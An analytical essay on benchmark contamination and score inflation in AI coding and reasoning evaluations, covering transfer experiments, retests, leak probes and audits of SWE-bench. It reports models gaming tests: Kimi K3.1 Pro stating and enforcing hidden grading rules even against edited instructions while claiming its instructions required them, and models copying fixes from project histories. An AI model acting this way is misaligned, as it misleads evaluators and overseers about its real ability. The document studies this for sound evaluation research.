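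Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. With 359 test items and one attempt at each, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The results also differ by task, which the totals don't show. Six of the seven public models got slightly better at writing methods, while six got worse at completing them and six got worse at repairing them.

A more serious limitation is that the tests ran without agent software. The seven models had learned to search files, edit them and run commands over many steps, but the tests required them to answer in a single response. The worst result, a fall from 51% to 2% in completing methods, came from a small model that sometimes stopped following instructions. The unfamiliar format may therefore explain part of the apparent failure to transfer.

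*Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two of the same models on two tasks that do use agent software, writing tests that expose a bug and building a software library. The table combines the two studies, and each figure is the change in percentage points from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Task | Source | R2E-Gym model | SWE-smith model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | both | +27.4 | +33.2 |
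| Writing a method | Shibaev and colleagues | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Completing a method | Shibaev and colleagues | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Repairing a method | Shibaev and colleagues | −6.7 | −7.2 |
| Algorithm problems | Shibaev and colleagues | +1.5 | −2.9 |
| Writing tests | Xie and colleagues | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Building a library | Xie and colleagues | +3.2 | +4.0 |

Even with agent software, the gains elsewhere are a small fraction of the 27 or 33 points gained on SWE-bench. Anyone who used the SWE-bench gains to measure general programming ability would have greatly overestimated these models.

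The reason may be that the base model was so weak. It solved only 7% of SWE-bench and often repeated the same action until the run ended. Xie and colleagues trained it only on four exercises simpler than issue fixing, such as finding a function from its description and leaving a comment there. Its SWE-bench score rose to 32.4%, and the share of runs without such loops rose from 71% to 98%. When the researchers removed the file-editing steps from one exercise, most of the benefit to SWE-bench disappeared. Much of what these models learned was how to operate the tools, which strongly affects SWE-bench scores.

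Unlike the narrowly trained models, this one improved on every task, by 7.9 points in writing tests and 5.1 in building libraries. Practising on the software projects that SWE-bench uses didn't help it any further. A large rise on SWE-bench can therefore come from practising general skills, without any training on the benchmark's type of task.

The most favourable evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks the model passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. The tasks had the same formats as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, but the researchers checked that none overlapped with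 a test item.

The model improved on all six benchmarks that the researchers tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench; from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which requires writing new features; and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, where a task can take hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Four of the six benchmarks appeared after the researchers had collected the training tasks, and two of the tests used a harness that was not used in training.

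Mehta and colleagues also examined how training had changed the model. The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with 59% of its failed attempts passing at least four-fifths of the relevant tests. In one case it met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it was more likely to complete every requirement and to test its work against the specification, which are habits useful well beyond any one benchmark.

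The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks and has an interest in showing that the tasks are effective. They ran each benchmark once, and their run of the original model on DeepSWE scored 4.5 points below the published figure, which indicates how much single runs can vary. All six benchmarks involve programming, so the results don't cover other fields.

It is unclear why this experiment found so much more transfer than the others. It used a far stronger model, reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and two types of task instead of one. Shibaev and colleagues' results hint that reinforcement learning may matter. Of their seven models, only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tests than it declined on, and it too was trained with reinforcement learning. But it started from a different base model than the other six, and its gains were small.

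### Giving every model the same practice

The experiments so far measure how much practice raises a score. Whether practice also steepens a trend depends on whether newer models have had more of it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt investigated this for the years when MMLU and GSM8K were the leading benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

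They took 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, when developers began to describe adding test-like material to pretraining. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the compute used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how many points higher newer models score than older ones pretrained with the same compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

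Next, they trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

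As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the older models on this material. This produced artificial leads of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the real ones. These leads also disappeared when all the models received the same fine-tuning.

This is direct evidence of an error in the trend's slope, because the newer models' scores were more distorted than the older ones'. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculate that the correction shrinks the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth, but this figure is for progress at a given level of computing power. Capability charts plot scores against release dates, and newer models usually have more computing power, which still raised scores when models had practised equally. The correction therefore removes much less than five-sixths of the rise on such a chart. The effect may also level off, because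 a model that has already practised thoroughly gains little from more practice.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently. Afterward, the average agreement between two rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Unequal preparation had therefore caused much of the disagreement.

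*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to train models on a benchmark using only one question with a known answer. Each model trained first on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions without seeing their answers, and was rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the base model and the fine-tuned versions had all trained this way, the gap almost disappeared. Only models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions stayed ahead.

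Unequal practice can also make a score too low. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly on a clinical diagnosis benchmark at first but were about as accurate as doctors after practice. A low score on an unfamiliar type of test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

### When practice is real learning

The main objection to these corrections is that practice on a type of task can teach the skill itself. If an older model catches up with a newer one after training on 600,000 mathematics problems, practice could produce the newer model's lead, but that lead was still useful to anyone who needed such problems solved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider the practice improper, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed for everyone.

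Evidence suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from the question format. When the researchers scored the models by how likely they found each full answer, instead of asking them to pick from a list of options, the lead fell from 7 points to less than 1. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, and then they led by 11 to 12 points. This also makes leaked questions less likely to be the main cause, since the questions were the same in both formats. The researchers did not run this test on GSM8K, where the 19-point lead may reflect a good deal of real mathematical skill.

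A more general experiment would train one copy of a model on tasks like those in the benchmark and another copy on unrelated tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. Both copies would then take three tests: new questions in the benchmark's format, questions that require the same skill in another format, and different tasks for which the skill is useful. Before each test, both copies would receive the same brief training in its format. If the benchmark training taught only the format, the first copy's lead should largely disappear. If it taught the skill, the lead should remain on all three tests.

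These experiments are informative only if the training and test tasks are well chosen. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience in business tasks, advises against training tasks that demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test, because the agent may then only be reusing a template. It also advises against training tasks that have nothing in common with the test, because a lack of improvement would not be evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules across five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks. The tests also need to be moderately difficult, so that the two copies of the model do not both score near chance or near the maximum.

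Points on different benchmarks are not equivalent, so the result also needs to be compared with a reference, such as a larger model from the same family. Suppose the larger model scores 20 points more than the original on the benchmark and 15 points more on the other tasks. If the copy trained towards the benchmark gains the same 20 points on it but only 5 on the other tasks, about a third of its gain is general. The experiment by Mehta and colleagues comes closest to this design. It used new benchmarks and an unfamiliar harness, but did not include a second copy trained on something else.

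### From small and open models to the frontier

Researchers mostly use small or open models because these experiments require access to a model's parameters and, ideally, its training data. Zhang and colleagues had the resources to fine-tune only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy. Outsiders therefore cannot easily give the leading models equal training for a benchmark.

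The MuSR experiment used small models, but it shows that a benchmark can be gamed even when its exact questions are missing from the training data. The same could happen in larger models, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs of both benchmark targeting and leaked test content in recent releases.

The size of the effect in frontier models is much harder to infer from these experiments. The distortion could be larger than in Olmo 3, because frontier developers use far larger training sets, which probably contain more near copies, and many now deliberately generate variations of existing problems. But a frontier model can already operate tools and follow a format, so it cannot gain 30 points by learning to do so, as the 32-billion-parameter programming models did. Its developer also trains it on many types of task at once, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, varied training transferred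 better than training on issue fixing alone. The results for Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that practice may improve general skill more readily in strong models, but they come from one model and one training run.

Researchers can learn even less about the current slope from small models. To measure it, they would have to repeat the same experiment on successive generations and see whether the share of the gain that transfers is falling. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, but those models predate today's agents, and current models have saturated the benchmarks used. Frontier developers could run such a comparison, for example by leaving one type of task out of training in each generation and measuring how much the scores on it still rise.

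## Retests on new questions and searches for leaked ones

Outsiders who cannot train a frontier model can still retest it on new questions. The drop in its score measures how much memorised answers inflated the old score only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. If a model falls from 80% to 70%, the two scores alone don't show whether it had memorised some of the old answers or the new questions are harder.

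### Matching the difficulty

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark that had been heavily used for years. To match the original test set as closely as they could, they took photos from the same website and period, paid online workers to check whether each photo fitted its label, and chose photos whose labels drew about as much agreement as the original ones. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, a loss equal to about five years of progress on the benchmark.

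The models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against what seemed the obvious cause of the lower scores, that researchers had gradually overfitted to the old photos over years of tuning. If they had, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, but they lost slightly less. The old scores overstated how well the models did on new photos, but not how fast they improved.

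Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. When they instead chose the photos that workers agreed on most, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the new photos were matched to the old ones. Only a few workers judged each photo, so some photos reached the required level of agreement by luck and were less clear than the old ones. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. After correcting for it, they could not explain 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average.

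Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known retest of language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and a few families, such as Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every model size. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, so memorisation probably played a part, but the relationship was loose (the squared rank correlation was 0.36).

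The scores of the frontier models of the time barely dropped, partly because they were already near the maximum. A model that could solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memorised answers. Slightly harder questions also lower such a model's score less. On a logistic curve like the ones behind the capability charts, an increase in difficulty that lowers one model's score from 50% to 35% lowers another's only from 95% to 91%. Small drops near the top of a benchmark are therefore weak evidence about newer benchmarks, where the leading models still have room to gain.

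### Altered and enlarged coding tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) applied the idea to coding agents in *MaxxBench*. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase file names.

DeepSWE's makers tried to prevent contamination. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects they concern, so a model could not have learned the answers from those projects' histories. The graders also check what a program does rather than how it is written.

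*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran its own tests of both versions of the 89 tasks, using the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With so few tasks, each drop has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points, depending on how similar repeated attempts at a task are. Both drops are probably real, but the difference between them (13.3 against 15.8 points) could easily be due to chance.

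On METR's curve, again with a β of 0.6, DeepSeek's drop is about what we would expect if its time horizon were half as long, and Kimi's if its horizon were a little over a third as long. At doubling times of 3.6 to 7 months, these reductions correspond to between four and ten months of progress.

This reading holds only if the altered tasks are no harder. An extra requirement adds something to get right, and an unusual one goes against habits that usually serve programmers well. Human programmers might also sometimes forget the lowercase file names. Giving both versions to people would help check this, as would testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. If that model also lost 13 points, it would mean the alterations made the tasks harder. But whatever the cause, solving the familiar version of a task instead of the one given is a real weakness, because customers often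 have unusual requirements.

The problem is easier to see when a benchmark's makers increase the difficulty on purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports six models' scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
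| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The new version's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and its grading is stricter, so the average drop is not evidence of gaming. The differences between the six models' drops are more informative, because all six faced the same increase in difficulty. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which could happen if its developer had trained it more heavily for tasks like the old ones.

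Larger tasks might also reveal differences in ability that smaller ones don't. The six models' scores were within 8 points of each other on the old version, but span more than 21 points on the new one. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the models on new tasks of the old size. If SWE-2 kept its third place on those, task size would be the more likely cause of its fall.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

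Another design keeps the same problems but changes the language the model must answer in. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which are languages their inventors never meant for practical work. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a strip of memory and changing its contents. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play.

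Programming languages such as Brainfuck and Shakespeare are rare in training data. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. AI developers also have no commercial reason to train models to use these languages, so contamination and benchmark targeting are both unlikely.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose instructions lie on a two-dimensional grid. GPT-5.4 had up to five attempts at each problem, with error messages and test results after each one. Without such feedback, no model solved any problem in the esoteric languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

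The 89-point gap doesn't show how much the Python score is inflated, because the five other languages are harder to program in. Most people who write good Python would also do badly in them. All five are Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any algorithm in principle, but the program may be much harder to write. Adding two numbers takes a line or two of Python. In Brainfuck, a programmer has to turn the typed digits into numbers, add them one unit at a time and turn the result back into digits. Sharma and Chopra describe the languages as hard by design, even for a model with the full documentation in its prompt.

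The test measures only how far a model's programming skill carries over to an unfamiliar notation. In the rarest languages, the models failed mainly on syntax. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they had more trouble translating the algorithm into the language's operations. How similar a language is to familiar ones seems to matter a great deal. Sharma and Chopra cite earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

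A fairer retest would use a newly invented language that experienced programmers can learn in an afternoon. Models' results could then be compared with people's, and a model's failure would be harder to blame on the notation. If scores kept rising in Python over several generations of models but not in the new language, progress in programming would be narrower than the charts suggest. The results for GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries can't show such a trend because they cover only one moment.

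### Searching a model for test questions

Researchers can avoid having to match difficulty by testing whether a model has memorised the test questions. Older methods checked whether the model assigned unusually high probability to a benchmark's text, or whether it could complete a question from its first half. Neither method is conclusive, because text can be predictable without being memorised, and a model can infer much of the rest of a question from the half it is given.

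*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter method, the continuation probe. It works on base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation.
2. Switch off the signals that normally end an answer, so that the model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.
3. Compare each further question it writes with the benchmark's test set, ignoring everything that was in the prompt.
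4. Count a test item as leaked only if the question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer all match.
5. In a separate, ordinary evaluation, mark every leaked item wrong and leave the total number of items unchanged.

The last step gives the Anti-Hack score. Differences in capitalization and spacing are ignored, but paraphrases do not count as matches. For programming problems, the model must reproduce the reference solution, so a different program that works does not count.

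In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and then wrote 15 more. Fourteen of them matched test items exactly, including all four options and the right answer. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having trained on the test set.

The rule is reliable except on the benchmark WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. A model can therefore write the second sentence after seeing only the first. All four models in the study reproduced 13% to 14% of the benchmark's items, and the researchers do not regard these matches as evidence of leakage. The Anti-Hack average still deducts them, and they account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost.

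The table compares that model with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on five of the 20 benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages. ERNIE's accuracy on its remaining questions is calculated from the published scores and leak rates.

| Benchmark | ERNIE: leaked | ERNIE: original score | ERNIE: Anti-Hack | ERNIE: accuracy on remaining questions | DeepSeek: leaked | DeepSeek: original score | DeepSeek: Anti-Hack |
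|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 9.1 | 76.4 | 67.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 | 0.8 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 0 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 75 | 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Average of all 20 | – | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84 | – | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was the best of the four models by the original average but the worst by the Anti-Hack average. The average for Hy3-preview-Base, from the Chinese company Tencent, fell by only 1.3 points. The average for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base fell by 5.0, mostly because 74% of HumanEval had leaked into its training data.

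The Anti-Hack score is very severe because it counts every leaked question as a failure. On HumanEval, 158 of the 164 problems had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which left six. The model solved all six and scored 3.7% (6 out of 164), the highest score possible with that many problems leaked. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how much had leaked.

Scores on the questions that the probe did not find give a more lenient estimate. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did almost as well on these questions as on the leaked ones. On GPQA, it got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 51% on the whole set. When the leaked questions are excluded from all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base averages about 84%, which is about a point below its original score and still the highest of the four models.

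This estimate is probably too generous. A probe finds only what a model happens to recite, and if 96% of a test set was in the training data, the other 4% probably was too. The model's performance without the leaks could lie anywhere between the two averages, and narrowing that range would require a retest with new questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also had the highest score of the four on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where the strict rule found no leaks, so it is unlikely to be a weak model that merely memorised the answers. The leaks are certain, but 16.6 points is an upper estimate of how much the detected ones raised the model's score.

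A clean result does not prove that the data is clean either. The probe would miss the near copies that cause soft contamination, and it may miss exact copies that the model does not recite. The count also depends a good deal on how strict the rule is, even for a model with little leakage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval problems when a match had to include the reference solution, and 22% when it did not.

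### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

In agent benchmarks, the most valuable leak may be the grading rules rather than the answers. Hidden tests in coding benchmarks sometimes check for details missing from the task description. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined this problem in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark where agents carry out successive stages of a software project. Of the benchmark's 98 graded stages, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that an agent could neither find in the task nor infer.

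Agents failed 80.6% of the time on the parts of a project affected by such a test, and 48.4% of the time on comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking but did change some of their scores. An agent that already knows the missing names has a clear advantage without being better at programming.

Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found what looks like knowledge of hidden tests in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated grading rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises Schaeffer and Räuker's report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*.

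They also edited task files so that the written instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule. This is the strongest evidence. A model good at inferring unstated rules might have arrived at this one because it is sensible, but it would have dropped the rule once the instructions contradicted it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then repeated the search for hidden rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. Another language model judged whether each statement matched a hidden rule and had no source in the instructions. While solving 63 tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule in 9 of them (14.3%) and Kimi K3 in 1 (1.6%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time.

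They also wrote the start of the model's reasoning, so that it went on to list the instructions it had supposedly received. With this prompting, the figures rose to 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden test checks.

The chorale is a weaker example than it looks because a musician might guess a choir's customary ranges. The prompting also encourages the model to invent instructions, which may explain why Kimi K3 produced some too. The results from normal solving are better evidence. In one laboratory-analysis task, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation. Despite a concern about the physics, it left the correction out on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The task contained no such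 prohibition, and the answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

It is unclear how the model learned the hidden rules. The test files may have been in its training data, or reinforcement learning on the same tasks could have rewarded solutions that obeyed the rules, even if the model never read the tests. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. The increase in recall therefore probably came from that later training.

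### Whether the gap grows from one generation to the next

These results make it hard to apply a single correction to every model. Leaked items accounted for at most 1.3 points of one base model's scores and up to 16.6 points of another's on the same 20 benchmarks. The GSM1k results also varied widely between model families. A chart that combines models from many developers can therefore mix accurate scores with badly inflated ones, and its slope may depend on which developer holds the record in a given month.

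The continuation probes covered four open base models, all from Chinese companies. The leading closed models are harder to examine in this way because their developers do not usually release the base versions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) does report contamination in the company's own GPT-5.2 and in models from Anthropic and Google. But the figures for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base do not show how much leaks have added to the scores at the top of METR's chart or Epoch AI's index.

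The drop on a retest inflates the slope of the trend only if it grows from one generation of models to the next. It did not grow on ImageNet. In the GSM1k study, the most capable models had some of the smallest drops, although they were also close to the maximum score. Neither result is strong evidence about 2026, when developers train agents on large collections of tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

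In the more recent case of the two Kimi models, the sign of inflation did grow, from 1 of 63 tasks to 9. Its effect on the score is unknown, because a model may state a hidden rule in a task it would have passed anyway. For the cases that the judge caught, however, we can estimate a rough upper limit. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Maier. If the model passed all nine tasks only because of the hidden rules, its score without them would be about 51%. On METR's curve, again with a β of 0.6, that difference corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

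A doubling within a single release would be more than fast enough to explain the recent acceleration in METR's chart. But the estimate for Kimi is an extreme case from one developer and one benchmark. The effect would also be hard to repeat, because a benchmark has a limited number of hidden rules. Once a model's training has covered them all, its successor gains nothing more from them, and the inflation stops growing until developers start training for the next benchmark.

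Running the same retest on successive models from each developer would give a much better answer. The rerun of MaxxBench included Kimi K3.1 Pro but not Kimi K3, so it shows the drop for only one generation. If Kimi K3 also lost about 16 points on the altered tasks, the likely cause would be the alterations or score inflation that was the same for both models, and the measured progress between the two models would stand. If it lost only 5 points, about 11 points of the apparent progress on the original tasks would be in doubt.

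Such a series would have to compare models at similar starting scores or convert the drops to horizons. The researchers would also have to keep the new tasks private, because a published retest can enter the training data of the next generation of models. Their drop would then shrink because they had already seen the new tasks.

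## Audits of benchmarks and leaderboards

Audits examine the test, whereas retests and leak searches examine a model. Audits check whether people could solve the tasks as written, whether the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and how the leaderboard treats its entries. Flaws in a test can make models look too good, as when a grader accepts unfinished work, or too weak, as when a task is impossible.

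### SWE-bench Verified from release to retirement

The best-documented case is the original SWE-bench, where scores were at first too low. The benchmark was released in 2023 and drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. It checks a model's fix with hidden tests that each project's developers wrote for their own fix, so a correct solution can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a hidden test that required the exact wording of a warning message, which the developers had settled on in a discussion that the model could not read.

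OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three of them rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three reported a serious flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. After removing 68.3% of the tasks for these and other reasons, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

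GPT-4o, using the best agent software OpenAI tried, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained a larger share of quick fixes, which explains part of the increase. But success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so impossible tasks had probably lowered the old scores.

By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required code details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other problems.

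These percentages apply only to the 138 hard tasks. Of those, 82 are flawed, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could solve any of the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. The flawed tasks could then cause the slowdown in scores even if models were improving as fast as before.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, which roughly indicates how much inside knowledge could add near the top of the scale. However, some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and leaked fixes could also have helped on ordinary tasks.

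OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one task when given only its ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed too much, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaked hints. The contamination is well established, but OpenAI's statement includes no count of contaminated tasks and no estimate of the points gained.

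OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting the scores. That conclusion is most convincing for the last few percentage points. Over-strict tests cannot explain the earlier climb from 33% to 75%, because they lower scores. The audit does not measure how much leaked solutions contributed to that climb. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests with 484 of the 500 tasks, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

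### What happened to the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a larger gain than SWE-bench Verified had seen in eighteen months.

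OpenAI therefore audited the new benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

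With so many broken tasks, a score of 80.3% is surprisingly high. The model passed 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed 56 broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete work, account for some of these passes. They were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it must still have passed at least 26 tasks (36 by the engineers' count) whose main problem was an over-strict test or a missing or misleading instruction.

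A model that has learned a project's conventions may choose the names the project's tests expect. It may also have memorized the original fix, or find it during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI classified the tasks but did not establish how models had passed the broken ones, so its audit cannot show how much of the 57-point rise was real.

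### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for such cases: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with four things:

- the results of any audit of the benchmark
- the hidden requirements that its tests assume
- the checks made for leaked test items
- a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks, if there is one

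Ganhotra argues that developers already know enough to doubt their own figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic reported a score for Claude Opus 4.7 with a similar note.

The second score, on the cleaner subset, would be the most useful addition for measuring trends. If scores on all tasks rose faster from model to model than scores on the subset, the full benchmark would probably exaggerate progress. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for SWE-Bench Pro because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

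Publishing the hidden requirements is riskier. Developers could train models to meet them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro already seems to have learned some of the hidden rules in Terminal-Bench. Writing the requirements into the task descriptions would be safer, because every model would then get the same information and a leak would give no advantage.

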